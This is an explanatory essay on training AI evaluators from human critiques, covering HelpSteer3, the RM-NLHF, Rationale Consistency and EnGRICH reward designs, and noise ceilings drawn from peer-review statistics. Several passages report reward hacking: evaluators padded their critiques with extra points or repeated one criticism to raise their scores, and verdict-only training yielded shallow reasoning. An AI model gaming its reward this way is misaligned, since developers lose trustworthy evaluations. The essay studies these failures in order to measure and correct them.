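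The comparisons have a high weighted kappa, 0.89, but this is weak evidence of how well the original annotators agreed. The developers had already filtered out disagreement, as they did with the longer critiques, so no two remaining choices for a pair of answers were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. Weighted kappa penalises two choices more the further apart they are. Given the spread of preferences in the data, annotators who disagreed as much as this filter allows would still get a kappa of about 0.7.

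### Imitation

The simplest way to use a critique is to train a model to predict it word by word, given the prompt and the answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) did this with critiques of summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, and HelpSteer3 includes a dataset for the same purpose. That dataset has several people's critiques of each answer, so that the model doesn't learn to copy just one.

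A model that imitated annotators perfectly would mention each fault as often as they do. If one annotator in fifty reports a certain kind of bug, the model would report it one time in fifty, even if it could find the bug every time. Imitation training also weights every word equally, so a stock opening phrase counts as much as the words that identify an error.

Li and colleagues trained two small open models to imitate 12,000 human critiques and then tested their verdicts on seven benchmarks. The average accuracy of Gemma 3 12B rose from 63.1% to 65.2%, but that of Qwen3-4B fell from 62.9% to 61.4%. Rewarding the same models for correct verdicts, without using the critiques, raised their averages to 67.4% and 65.9%, although that training used 60,000 examples.

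### Rewarding the verdict alone

In reward-based training, the model writes several critiques, often eight, of the same pair of answers, each ending in a verdict. A rule scores each critique. Training then makes the words in critiques with above-average scores more likely and the words in those with below-average scores less likely.

Suppose the reward is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, and six of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.75, so each right attempt is 0.25 above it and each wrong one is 0.75 below. An attempt that found the decisive error is reinforced as much as one that reached the right verdict for an irrelevant reason, such as liking the headings. If all eight verdicts are right, every attempt's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that pair.

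Zongqi Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3's validation data to measure how often right verdicts came with flawed critiques. The rate was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter evaluator. The team compared these critiques with human ones, so a critique that gave a different but valid reason counted as flawed. This may also partly explain why it found so little bad reasoning behind right answers in mathematics, where two sound solutions to a problem usually have more in common than two sound critiques do.

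*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence against verdict-only training, showing that it can make an evaluator's reasons worse than they were before training. The researchers had an AI model check each of an evaluator's reasons for faults that can be identified without comparing it with a human critique. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from about 18% before training to 62% after verdict-only training. The evaluator also cited less concrete evidence and made more vague claims, such as saying that some code contained a logical error without saying where. The researchers argue that the model drops careful checking in favour of easier cues because checking has little effect on whether the verdict is right.

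### Grading critiques by comparison

To reward good reasons, a developer needs an automatic way to grade them. One option is to ask an AI model whether a critique is correct, and another is to ask it how well the critique matches a human one. Zongqi Wang and colleagues tested both on 49 evaluator critiques that they had labelled correct or incorrect by hand. The table shows how often each method agreed with their labels.

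| Grading model | Judging the critique directly | Comparing its core arguments with the human critique's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

Comparison scored higher with every model, but the test has several weaknesses. With 49 critiques, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 14 points. The labellers may have had the human critique in front of them, which would favour comparison. GPT-4o mini's score of 27% on a yes-or-no question is well below chance, so the model probably erred mostly in one direction, for example by approving almost everything. The gap also shrinks from 47 points to 18 as the grading model gets stronger, and all three models are now old, so direct judging may have caught up since.

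In the same test, when Gemini compared all the arguments and not just the core ones, its results matched the labels 94% of the time using recall, the share of the human's points that the evaluator also made. They matched only 80% of the time using precision, the share of the evaluator's points that the human also made. Extra points lower precision but not recall, which suggests that many critiques with extra points were good.

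However, recall was a bad reward. An evaluator trained on it learned to write too many points, which raised the chance that some would match. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

### Three reward designs

Zongqi Wang and colleagues chose a compromise between precision and recall for their design, RM-NLHF (reward modelling from natural language human feedback). GPT-5 mini lists the core arguments in both critiques, meaning those strong enough to justify the verdict by themselves, and decides which ones match. The score is F1, also called the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of core arguments in the two critiques.

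An attempt earns −1 if it breaks the required format and 0 if its verdict is wrong. If the verdict is right:

reward = 1 + λ if F1 is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. Even this reward could be gamed. After long training, the evaluator began to repeat the same criticism over and over, so the developers told GPT-5 mini to give an F1 of zero to any critique that repeats itself.

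Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. A second model, trained on those pairs, predicts the reward for the rest. It keeps learning throughout training because the evaluator's critiques change.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses a stricter comparison. GPT-5 turns the annotators' comments on a pair of answers into a list of specific faults, leaving out praise, vague remarks and contradictory statements. The evaluator lists its own reasons, most important first. A matching procedure called MetaJudge scores each possible match from 0 to 1 and lets each reason match only one human point, so that a sweeping complaint can't earn credit for several specific ones. The resulting measure, Rationale Consistency, is a form of recall:

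rationale consistency = total score of the matches / number of human points

In one test case, a user wants adverts of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both picked the answer that the annotators preferred. o3 pointed out that the other answer broke the limit and never named the product, and matched three of the four points in the human critique. o3-mini matched none. It praised the winner for its emoji and for a heading that promised fewer than 100 characters, but didn't check the length of either answer.

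Across 1,000 such cases, the best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the points humans had made when each model was limited to a fixed number of reasons, such as five. Binghai Wang and colleagues see this as a lot of room for improvement. How much room there is depends on how many of those points another annotator would have recovered, which they didn't measure.

For training, they lift the limit on the number of reasons and use average precision, which takes their order into account. For each reason that matches, one works out what share of the list up to and including that reason matches. Average precision is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human points, and

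reward = average precision × verdict

where the verdict counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Both parts are necessary. When the developers rewarded the reasons alone, the evaluator gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

*EnGRICH* doesn't compare critiques with human ones directly during the evaluator's training. Instead, it checks each critique against a list of one to five key points. The component that writes the list first learns from key points that a large AI model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracted from human critiques. Another component labels each key point MATCH if the evaluator's critique covers it correctly, MISSING if the critique leaves it out or covers only part of it, and INCORRECT if the critique contradicts it. The score is

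q = 2 × MATCH / (2 × MATCH + MISSING + 2 × INCORRECT)

and a right verdict earns 1 + λq, with λ set to 0.5. With three matches, one missing point and one incorrect one, q is 6/9, or 0.67. If the critique had left out the incorrect point, q would have been 6/8, or 0.75, so silence costs less than a mistake.

On the 48,000 training pairs without a human critique, Li and colleagues reward the component that writes the lists when its key points score critiques with right verdicts above those with wrong ones. On the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, it must also rank critiques with equally good verdicts in the same order as the human-derived list would. The human critiques therefore set the initial criteria, and training on verdicts then changes them. The component can keep a key point because critiques that cover it tend to have right verdicts, even if no annotator had that point in mind.

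### True points that the annotator left out

The designs differ most in how they treat a valid criticism that the human critic didn't make. Suppose the rice answer loses to a safer one, and the only human critique is Ana's, which objects to keeping rice for two weeks. An evaluator picks the right answer and gives one of the sets of reasons below. The table assumes that λ is 0.5 for RM-NLHF too, that GPT-5 mini counts every reason as a core argument, and that Ana's objection is the only key point on EnGRICH's list. The designs use different reward scales, so readers should compare rewards only within a column.

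| Evaluator's reasons, in order | RM-NLHF | Rationale Consistency | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Two weeks, left out overnight | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Left out overnight, two weeks | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Two weeks, left out overnight, no advice on reheating | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Left out overnight | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under RM-NLHF, the evaluator keeps its bonus here if it makes one extra point, but loses all of it if it makes two. In general, it earns the bonus only if the number of matches is more than a quarter of the two critics' combined total of points. The evaluator therefore does best by making only the points it expects the annotator to have made.

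Under Rationale Consistency, an unmatched point lowers the reward if it is at the top of the list but not if it is at the end. Leaving rice out overnight is arguably the worse fault, yet an evaluator that ranks it first earns half as much as one that ranks it last. If it is the only reason given, the reward is zero, the same as for choosing the unsafe answer. This also gives the evaluator some reason to pad its list, since an extra point at the end might match something and can't lower the reward.

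EnGRICH ignores any point that isn't on its list. Its list may be fairer than Ana's critique. If annotators often complain about food left at room temperature, the component that writes the list may include the overnight storage even though Ana didn't mention it. That would reduce noise from individual omissions, but not the bias against faults that annotators rarely report.

None of the three designs checks whether an unmatched point is true. If the evaluator replaced its point about overnight storage with an invented fault, every reward in the table would stay the same. RM-NLHF discourages both true and invented additions, while EnGRICH penalizes neither.

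### What the critiques added

Each team compared its design with training on verdicts alone. The figures are average accuracies.

| Design | Model | Benchmarks | Verdicts only | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Rationale Consistency | Qwen3-14B | 2 | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Rationale Consistency | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2 | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| EnGRICH | Qwen3-4B | 7 | 65.9% | 69.2% |
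| EnGRICH | Gemma 3 12B | 7 | 67.4% | 70.3% |

The RM-NLHF gain is 1.9 points before rounding. Zongqi Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8% for the full method, which would make the gain 3.2 points, but that average leaves out one of the seven benchmarks.

RM-NLHF and Rationale Consistency each compared two versions of an evaluator whose training differed only in the reward, so the gains come from rewarding the reasons. But the critique reward also depends on another AI model's judgement of what counts as a core argument or a match, so some of the gains may not come from the human critiques. Repeating the training with AI-written reference critiques and the same matching model would separate the two effects, but neither team did this.

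The largest gains for Rationale Consistency were on JudgeBench, where accuracy rose from 70.0% to 79.1% for the smaller model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger one. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and its answers can be checked, so the evaluators must have learned something more general than the annotators' tastes.

Neither method did as well when Li and colleagues ran it for comparison with EnGRICH. RM-NLHF scored 66.3% on Qwen3-4B and 67.2% on Gemma, almost the same as verdict-only training. Rationale Consistency scored 65.9% and 66.6%, but it could use only the 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs that had human critiques. The re-runs also used different models from the original studies, and researchers have less incentive to tune a rival's method than their own. Even so, the results are a reason not to expect gains as large as those first reported.

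EnGRICH's own gain comes partly from rewarding critiques and partly from giving the evaluator a second chance. When all eight attempts at a pair are wrong, the developers show the evaluator the key points and how one of its critiques did on them, then let it try again. Without this second chance, average accuracy is 68.3% for Qwen and 69.3% for Gemma, so rewarding the critiques alone adds about two points.

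Another test suggests that learning from human critiques alone is not enough. When the component that writes the key points stopped learning after training on the human-derived lists, accuracy was only 66.2% for Qwen and 66.7% for Gemma, slightly above verdict-only training for one model and below it for the other. Most of the benefit appeared only when the component kept learning during the evaluator's training, mainly from pairs that had verdicts but no critiques.

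The most direct test of the human critiques kept all 60,000 verdicts and varied how many pairs came with a critique (0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000). Both the evaluator's accuracy and the quality of its critiques improved with each increase. This is the best available evidence that human critiques add something that verdicts don't. However, the test doesn't fully isolate their effect, because Qwen3.7-Max turned the critiques into key points, so more human critiques also meant more help from a much larger model.

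Language models trained with these evaluators also improved. In AI-judged comparisons, a model trained with RM-NLHF beat one trained with a verdict-only evaluator 52% of the time and lost 39%, and it wrote shorter answers. A model scored 69.1% on creative writing with Rationale Consistency and 62.0% without it, but the gain on difficult general prompts was within the margin of error.

AI judges made all those comparisons, and they may share preferences with the AI models that helped to train the evaluators. EnGRICH's developers also ran a test that avoids this problem by using software to check whether a model has followed explicit instructions. The model scored 84.8% before training, 83.7% after training with a verdict-only evaluator, and 87.1% after training with EnGRICH.

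## The noise ceiling: the best score a perfect evaluator could get

Even a perfect evaluator would lose marks when scored against human critiques, because people make mistakes and leave things out. The best score it could expect is the noise ceiling. The human baseline is the score a second competent person would get against the same critiques. The ceiling is usually higher than the baseline, because the second person also makes mistakes and leaves things out.

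A perfect evaluator here is one that knows the true quality of each work and every real fault in it, but doesn't know who wrote the reference critique or what that person tends to mention.

### Scores

Suppose each reviewer's score is the work's true quality plus an error that is unrelated to the quality or to other reviewers' errors. Reliability is then the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality, and it follows that:

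correlation between two reviewers = reliability

correlation between a perfect evaluator and one reviewer = √reliability

The ceiling is the square root of the reliability because only the reviewer's score contains error. Bornmann and colleagues found a reliability of 0.34 for journals, so two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.34 and a perfect evaluator's scores would correlate with one reviewer's at 0.58. The confidence interval around 0.34 puts the ceiling between 0.53 and 0.63, and their lower estimate of 0.23 would put it at 0.48.

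Averaging reviewers' scores raises the ceiling. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 3 × 0.34 / (1 + 2 × 0.34), or 0.61, so the ceiling is 0.78. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment by Beygelzimer and colleagues, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of about 0.58, which implies a similar ceiling of about 0.76. Reaching a ceiling of 0.95 would take 18 reviewers per paper.

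A developer can divide an evaluator's correlation with reviewers' scores by the ceiling to estimate its correlation with true quality. A correlation of 0.50 with single reviewers' scores implies a correlation of 0.50 / 0.58, or 0.86, with true quality. A correlation of 0.50 with the average of three reviewers' scores implies only 0.64.

Paid annotators may be no more reliable than journal reviewers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 for MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between AI answers. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3, annotators' helpfulness ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.465 before filtering. If these statistics roughly estimate one annotator's reliability, the ceilings are 0.53 for MultiPref and 0.68 for HelpSteer2.

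HelpSteer2's kappa rose to 0.706 after its developers removed annotators they didn't trust and kept the three most similar ratings of each answer. The implied ceiling of 0.84 is probably too high. If five people guess at random and a developer keeps the three closest guesses, those three will agree quite well, but their average will still be a guess. The kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3's preferences has the same problem.

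All these ceilings count errors that reviewers share as part of true quality. In the earlier example of critics who all overrate long answers, an evaluator that made the same error would correlate with a single critic at 0.71, while an evaluator that judged quality correctly would reach only 0.58.

### Accept-or-reject verdicts

The two NeurIPS committees disagreed on 23% of papers. Suppose every paper has a right decision, and each committee independently gets it wrong with the same probability e. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

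2e(1 − e) = 0.23

which gives an e of about 0.13. A perfect evaluator would then agree with one committee on about 87% of papers.

An evaluator that rejected every paper would agree with a committee 77.3% of the time, because the committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average. That is slightly more often than the two real committees agreed with each other (77.0%).

Equal error rates are also implausible here, because they would mean that only about 13% of papers deserved acceptance and that just over half of the accepted papers should have been rejected. A committee is also very unlikely to reject outstanding papers as often as borderline ones. The table shows the ceiling under different assumptions. Every row keeps the observed disagreement, and every row except the first roughly keeps the observed acceptance rate.

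| Assumption about errors | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Equally likely on every paper | 86.7% |
| 32% on papers that deserve acceptance, 9% on the rest | 85.5% |
| More likely the closer a paper is to the line, with quality and errors following bell curves | about 84% |
| Confined to 46% of papers, on which committees toss a coin | 77.0% |

The first row gives the highest ceiling that 23% disagreement allows, because uneven errors always lower the ceiling. In the last row, no evaluator could do better than rejecting every paper. The third row seems the most realistic because it requires the two committees' underlying judgements to correlate at about 0.57, which is close to the correlation between their actual scores. The coin-toss version is too extreme, since on 24 of the papers each committee was unanimous but the two disagreed with each other.

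Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when one verdict is much more common than the other. Kappa separates the cases better. Rejecting everything scores a kappa of 0, a second committee scores 0.34, and a perfect evaluator would score about 0.59 under the assumptions in the second row.

A choice between two answers doesn't have this problem, because a developer can balance which answer comes first. The ceiling is still low if single judgements are unreliable. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for two reviewers, a perfect evaluator agrees with one reviewer's ordering of two randomly chosen works with probability

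1/2 + arcsin(√r) / π

where r is the reliability of one review. With r at 0.34 this is 70%, compared with 61% for a second reviewer. With r at 0.10, as among the best grant applications, it is 60%. An evaluator that scored 60% on such pairs could be perfect.

### Points

To model agreement on individual points, suppose a paper has N real faults, and critics independently report each fault with the same probability p and report nothing false. A fault in one review then has probability p of appearing in another, so coverage equals p. The average review contains N × p points.

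Kim and colleagues found 25.8% coverage and 8.8 points per review, so p is about 0.26 and N is 8.8 / 0.258, or about 34. Ecologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Here the first reviewer's points are the marked fish, and the second reviewer's points are the second catch.

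A perfect evaluator would correctly list all 34 faults. The table compares it with a second human, using first a single review as the reference and then three reviews pooled. Three reviews together contain 1 − (1 − 0.258)³, or 59%, of the faults.

| Reference | Critic | Critic's points that match | Reference points covered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | Second human | 26% | 26% | 0.26 |
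| One review | Complete evaluator | 26% | 100% | 0.41 |
| Three pooled reviews | Another human | 59% | 26% | 0.36 |
| Three pooled reviews | Complete evaluator | 59% | 100% | 0.74 |

A complete evaluator, which finds every fault and invents none, has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p) against one review, regardless of the number of faults. RM-NLHF, designed by Zongqi Wang and colleagues, gives a bonus only when F1 is above 0.5, which requires p to be above one third. At the peer-review rate, the complete evaluator would get the bonus about one time in seven, when the reference review happened to be unusually long.

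This applies peer-review numbers to a reward built for short answers, where overlap is probably higher. RM-NLHF also compares only core arguments, which should raise overlap further. If each annotator reports half of an answer's core faults, an evaluator that reports all of them would get an F1 of 0.67 and usually receive the bonus. Overlap may also fall as quality rises. Reviewers covered 43.8% of each other's points on rejected ICLR papers, which would give an F1 of 0.61, but only about 24% on the best papers, which would give 0.38. If annotators behave similarly, the bonus threshold will become harder to reach as AI answers improve.

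The estimate of 34 faults is rough. If some faults are easier to find than others, it is too low, because reviewers keep finding the same easy ones. For example, a paper with 84 faults would produce almost exactly the same review length and coverage if each reviewer had a 40% chance of reporting each of 13 faults and a 5% chance of reporting each of the other 71. False points make the estimate too high. If one point in seven is wrong and never matches another reviewer's, the paper has about 25 real faults, and the complete evaluator scores 0.45. The wide margin of error on coverage matters more than either of these problems, since a coverage of 50% would put the score at 0.67.

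In the example with 84 faults, an evaluator that lists all 84 gets an F1 score of only 0.19, while one that lists just the 13 popular faults gets 0.48. Both report only true faults, so the difference isn't due to accuracy. To approach the ceiling, an evaluator has to predict which faults people will mention rather than list every fault.

### The score of 0.4 on HelpSteer3

The best model recovered only about 40% of the points in HelpSteer3's human critiques. Binghai Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that current models had room to improve and were not yet reliable substitutes for humans in this role. That conclusion needs a human baseline, because another human might also recover less than 40%.

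HelpSteer3 reports agreement on verdicts but not on points, and the three teams that use its critiques for rewards don't include a human-to-human score in their main results either. Peer review gives some idea of what to expect. The estimates of coverage between reviewers ran from 14% to 35%, so a model that recovered 40% of a reviewer's points would do better than a typical fellow reviewer. But two annotators comparing the same pair of short answers probably overlap more than two reviewers of a long paper.

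The 0.4 is even harder to interpret because each model could give only a fixed number of reasons, such as five, while the human lists had three to seven points. Suppose a pair of answers has N points worth making and annotators are equally likely to mention any of them. An evaluator that gives five of these points will recover 5/N of the human list on average, however long the list is. That is 100% if N is five, 50% if it is ten, and 42% if it is twelve. A second annotator who made five valid points would do as well as a perfect evaluator.

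Twelve is a plausible number for two answers of nearly 300 words each, since a point can concern the strengths or weaknesses of either. If the number is about right, the best models are already close to the ceiling. If annotators instead nearly always pick the same few points, the ceiling is much higher and the models have room to improve. We can't tell from the published score which is true.

This criticism applies less to comparisons between models, because every model is scored against the same reference. o3 scored almost twice as high as o3-mini, and using a different AI matcher hardly changed the models' scores. But a model could score higher because it finds more real faults or because it better predicts which ones HelpSteer3's annotators mention.

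One result suggests that guessing plays a part. Binghai Wang's team trained an evaluator on HelpSteer3 critiques, and its score on HelpSteer3 rose from 0.25 to 0.37. On a set of creative-writing comparisons by different annotators, it rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. The evaluator may have learned the first group's habits, although creative writing is also a different task. Training on verdicts alone lowered the creative-writing score to 0.17, so rewarding the reasons prevented a decline. The creative-writing set began with 350 comparisons, each by three annotators, and the researchers removed those on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207. They don't specify what counted as disagreement, but the removal of 41% of the examples gives little reason to think that people would have scored close to 1.

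Li and colleagues' results give another reason not to read such scores as if a perfect evaluator would get 100%. Their best evaluator's critiques had an average F1 of only 19% against human critiques in HelpSteer3. Yet on a second measure, which compares core arguments, about 83% of its correct verdicts came with critiques that scored above 0.5 for agreement with the human's. GPT-5.5 did the matching for both measures. The same evaluator looks terrible on the first measure and good on the second, and a human score on each would show which impression is right.

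PeerReview Bench, a benchmark for AI reviewers from Kim's team, has a similar problem. Its F1 score combines the share of an AI reviewer's points that are correct, significant and well supported with the share of such human points that the AI also makes. The best of the twelve models in the main comparison scored 0.51. Kim and colleagues describe this as substantially below the "human ceiling", but they don't give a human score.

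Their other results allow a rough estimate of a human reviewer's F1. One human covers about 26% of another's points. That might rise to 35% for good points, if restricting the comparison to them helps humans as much as it helps AI reviewers. Experts rated 48% of the top-rated humans' points as good on all three criteria. With recall of 26% to 35% and precision of 48%, a human's F1 would be 0.34 to 0.40, and ten of the twelve models score higher than that. The benchmark's AI judge seems to accept more points than the experts did, so humans might score higher on the benchmark. But even if the judge accepted every point a human made, the human's F1 would be only 0.41 to 0.52. The best AI reviewers were probably already at or above the human baseline.

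*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for models that judge text, includes a human score for comparison. An automatic tool infers which verdict a written explanation supports. When people wrote the explanations, the inferred verdict matched their own only 82.7% of the time, partly because the tool makes mistakes. A model that scored 80% would therefore be less than three points below the human score, despite being 20 points below a perfect one.

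### Noise in training and noise in testing

A model can still become better than the people who trained it. If 13% of verdicts are wrong at random, the right verdict still earns the reward 87% of the time, so training will favour it, and the random errors will cancel out across thousands of examples. But noise slows training. If e is the share of verdicts that are wrong, the advantage of a right verdict over a wrong one is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the model needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many examples. It needs nearly twice as many when 13% of verdicts are wrong, and about six times as many when 30% are.

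Errors in test data don't cancel out in the same way. If an evaluator is truly right with probability a, its expected score against noisy verdicts is

e + a(1 − 2e)

When e is 0.13, evaluators that are right 90% and 95% of the time score about 79% and 83%. Testing on more examples makes those scores more precise but doesn't move them closer to 90% and 95%. A test set therefore benefits from having several people judge the same example, while for training, a developer may get more from labelling new examples once each.

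The argument that training averages out noise works less well for the points in a critique than for verdicts. Most people pick the right answer in an easy pair, so the most common verdict is usually correct. But most people who read an answer don't mention a given subtle fault, and more data only gives a more precise estimate of how rarely they do. The extra data makes an evaluator better at predicting annotators, but not at finding the faults they miss.

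A different objection to the complete evaluator is that nobody wants a list of 34 faults. A useful critique selects the ones that matter. In the rice example, any good critique would mention the overnight storage and the two weeks in the fridge and leave out complaints about punctuation.

Selection is a good reason not to use the complete evaluator as a model of good criticism, but an evaluator that selects still faces a ceiling. If critics chose at random among the true faults, an evaluator that picked the nine most serious ones would score about 0.26 against a single review, no better than a second human. It would score higher only to the extent that critics also prefer serious faults, which they seem to do somewhat. In Kim's study, one AI reviewer covered 27% of all human points but 36% of those that experts rated as correct, significant and well supported. Restricting the reference to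 serious faults should therefore raise the ceiling, but this reviewer still missed most of the good points.

### Leaving one person out

Developers can measure the human baseline on their own data instead of relying on peer-review numbers. They need critiques of the same works from several people. They set aside one person's critiques, score both those and the evaluator's against everyone else's, and repeat this for each person.

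With three critics, each person is scored against the other two, so the evaluator must be scored against the same two. At the peer-review rate, two reviews together contain 45% of the faults. A left-out reviewer would score an F1 of 0.33 against them, and the complete evaluator 0.62. If a developer scored the evaluator against all three reviews instead, the evaluator would gain an advantage because the larger pool offers more chances to match. The evaluator and the human critics should also have the same length limit.

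In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turn this comparison into a statistical test. For each item, they check whether the model or the left-out person is closer to the remaining annotators. Closeness can mean giving the same label or a similar score or, for free text, writing something similar. For each person, they then calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and vice versa.

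The model can beat a person even with a lower share, because the test subtracts an allowance from the person's share to account for the model being cheaper: 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model beats a person if its share is significantly higher than this reduced share, after a correction for multiple comparisons. It passes if it beats at least half of the people. The test needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items, though a smaller allowance can require up to 150.

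A raw score can mean little until it is compared with how often annotators agree. In one dataset, annotators chose which of 16 relationships linked two words. GPT-4o matched the majority only 38% of the time, but it passed because two annotators agreed only 33% of the time. In another, annotators identified the sentiment of restaurant reviews. A small Mistral model matched the majority 78% of the time but failed because annotators agreed 86% of the time. The comparison doesn't depend on how good the models were, so it still applies even though they are now old.

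Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best possible model under their test predicts the majority label, or the average score, and does at least as well as every annotator on every item. So a model that matches the human baseline can still be below the ceiling. Under the assumptions above, a developer can estimate the ceiling from the baseline. For scores, the ceiling is the square root of the correlation between two people. For points compared against one critique, it is 2c / (1 + c), where c is coverage.

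The original test requires the same people to label every item, which is impractical for a dataset like HelpSteer3 with thousands of annotators. *AltRA-Test* removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, the model passes if the test shows that disagreement (1 minus alpha) grows by less than 10%.

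Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each model used its best prompting method. In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, replacing a person with the model increased agreement. They also used an image dataset with known answers to check whether passing tracked accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human labellers passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

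The test works on labels and scores, so developers could use it straight away to compare evaluators' verdicts with annotators'. For critiques, they would need the free-text version of the earlier test and could measure closeness by coverage or F1. HelpSteer3 keeps three people's comments on each answer, so the data for a human baseline already exist. The baseline might be slightly high, because the dataset's developers chose those three comments for their similar grades.

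Passing the test means less when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below an alpha of 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below 0.2, though MultiPref didn't.

Both tests also use people as the standard, so an evaluator becomes more likely to fail when it reports a real bug that all the annotators missed.

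## Combining the points that critics raise

A developer who has several people's critiques of the same answer can combine their points into one reference. This gives a good evaluator more points to match, which raises the noise ceiling. The developer can include every point, only the points from critics whose verdicts agree, only the points that a majority of critics raised, or only the points that pass a validity check, meaning that someone has judged them true regardless of who made them.

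### Five critics and eight points

Suppose five critics read the answer that recommends leaving cooked rice on the counter overnight and then keeping it in the fridge for two weeks. Between them they make eight different points, six of which are true.

| Point | True? | Critics who raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks in the fridge is too long | Yes | 4 |
| Rice shouldn't stay out overnight | Yes | 3 |
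| There is no advice on reheating | Yes | 2 |
| There is no mention of freezing | Yes | 1 |
| There is no advice on cooling rice quickly | Yes | 1 |
| There is no warning that reheating may not make spoiled rice safe | Yes | 1 |
| Cooked rice should never go in the fridge | No | 2 |
| The answer doesn't mention a container | No | 1 |

In the next table, precision is the share of kept points that are true, and recall is the share of the six true points that the rule keeps.

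| Rule | True points kept | False points kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by a majority | 2 | 0 | 100% | 33% |
| Raised by at least two critics | 3 | 1 | 75% | 50% |
| Every point | 6 | 2 | 75% | 100% |
| Every point from the three critics with the closest verdicts | 4.7 | 1.5 | 76% | 78% |
| Every point that passes a check | 5.4 | 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

The last two rows are averages. The three-critic row assumes that a critic's verdict is unrelated to which points that critic makes, so the rule amounts to picking three critics at random. The last row assumes a check that passes 90% of true points and 20% of false ones.

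In this example, requiring two critics to raise a point is no more precise than keeping every point, because as many critics raised the false belief about fridges as complained about reheating. If only one critic had held that belief, the two-critic rule would have removed both false points, but it would still have removed half of the true ones.

Leaving a true point out of the reference does the most harm when evaluators lose marks for raising points that aren't in it. Including a false point does harm even when scoring counts only how many of the reference's points an evaluator raises, because evaluators that repeat the mistake gain marks.

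### Why a vote suits verdicts but not faults

When five people vote on whether an answer is good, they all answer the same question. Critics choose which points to raise, so a critic who doesn't mention that an answer suggests leaving food on the counter overnight hasn't voted that this is safe.

When a critic doesn't mention a point, that is only weak evidence against it. As a rough example, suppose a critic mentions a given real fault 26% of the time, the coverage rate among *Nature*-family reviewers, and makes a given false point 2% of the time. Each mention then multiplies the odds that the point is true by 0.26 / 0.02, or 13, while each silence multiplies them by 0.74 / 0.98, or about 0.76. If one critic mentions the point and four don't, the odds still end up about four times higher than they started.

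Combining verdicts is very different from combining points. If each critic is right 87% of the time and four out of five call an answer bad, the odds that it is good fall by a factor of about 300.

The 2% is invented, and a mention is much weaker evidence when many critics share a false belief. But majority voting fails even without shared false beliefs, because each critic is unlikely to mention any given fault. If each critic has a 26% chance of mentioning a fault, a majority would mention it 11% of the time with five critics and only 2% of the time with fifteen, so adding critics makes the rule worse. Keeping every point would catch the fault 78% of the time with five critics and 99% with fifteen.

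In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried an even stricter rule on their own HelpSteer3 critiques. They used a language model to turn each critique into short yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer is clear. They kept a criterion only if every other annotator of that answer had one with nearly the same meaning. This filter removed by far the most criteria, and about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million remained after all the filters. They sacrificed recall for precision to avoid training on badly specified criteria.

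Reward models trained on the surviving criteria did very well on benchmarks, so requiring unanimity can work when the aim is a good verdict, but it works less well for building a reference critique. Of the distinct criteria that survived, 55% were a single word, such as "clarity". This is partly because the model's task was to find general criteria, and partly because those are the criteria three people are most likely to share. For the rice answer, unanimity might keep "accuracy" but would drop the points about both unsafe instructions.

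### Keeping the critics whose verdicts agree

HelpSteer3's filter keeps or discards each critique whole, based on its verdict, and drops an answer if even its three closest grades are far apart. Zhilin Wang and colleagues' example of an outlier who is probably mistaken is an annotator who finds an answer slightly helpful when four others find it perfectly helpful.

That annotator may have misread the answer or may be the only one who noticed a serious bug, and the grades look the same in both cases. When most people miss a serious fault, the person who finds it will usually give the harshest grade, so this rule is especially likely to delete critiques of serious faults that are hard to see. Such cases may not be rare, since experienced contractors in the OpenAI experiment missed many of the bugs that others had planted.

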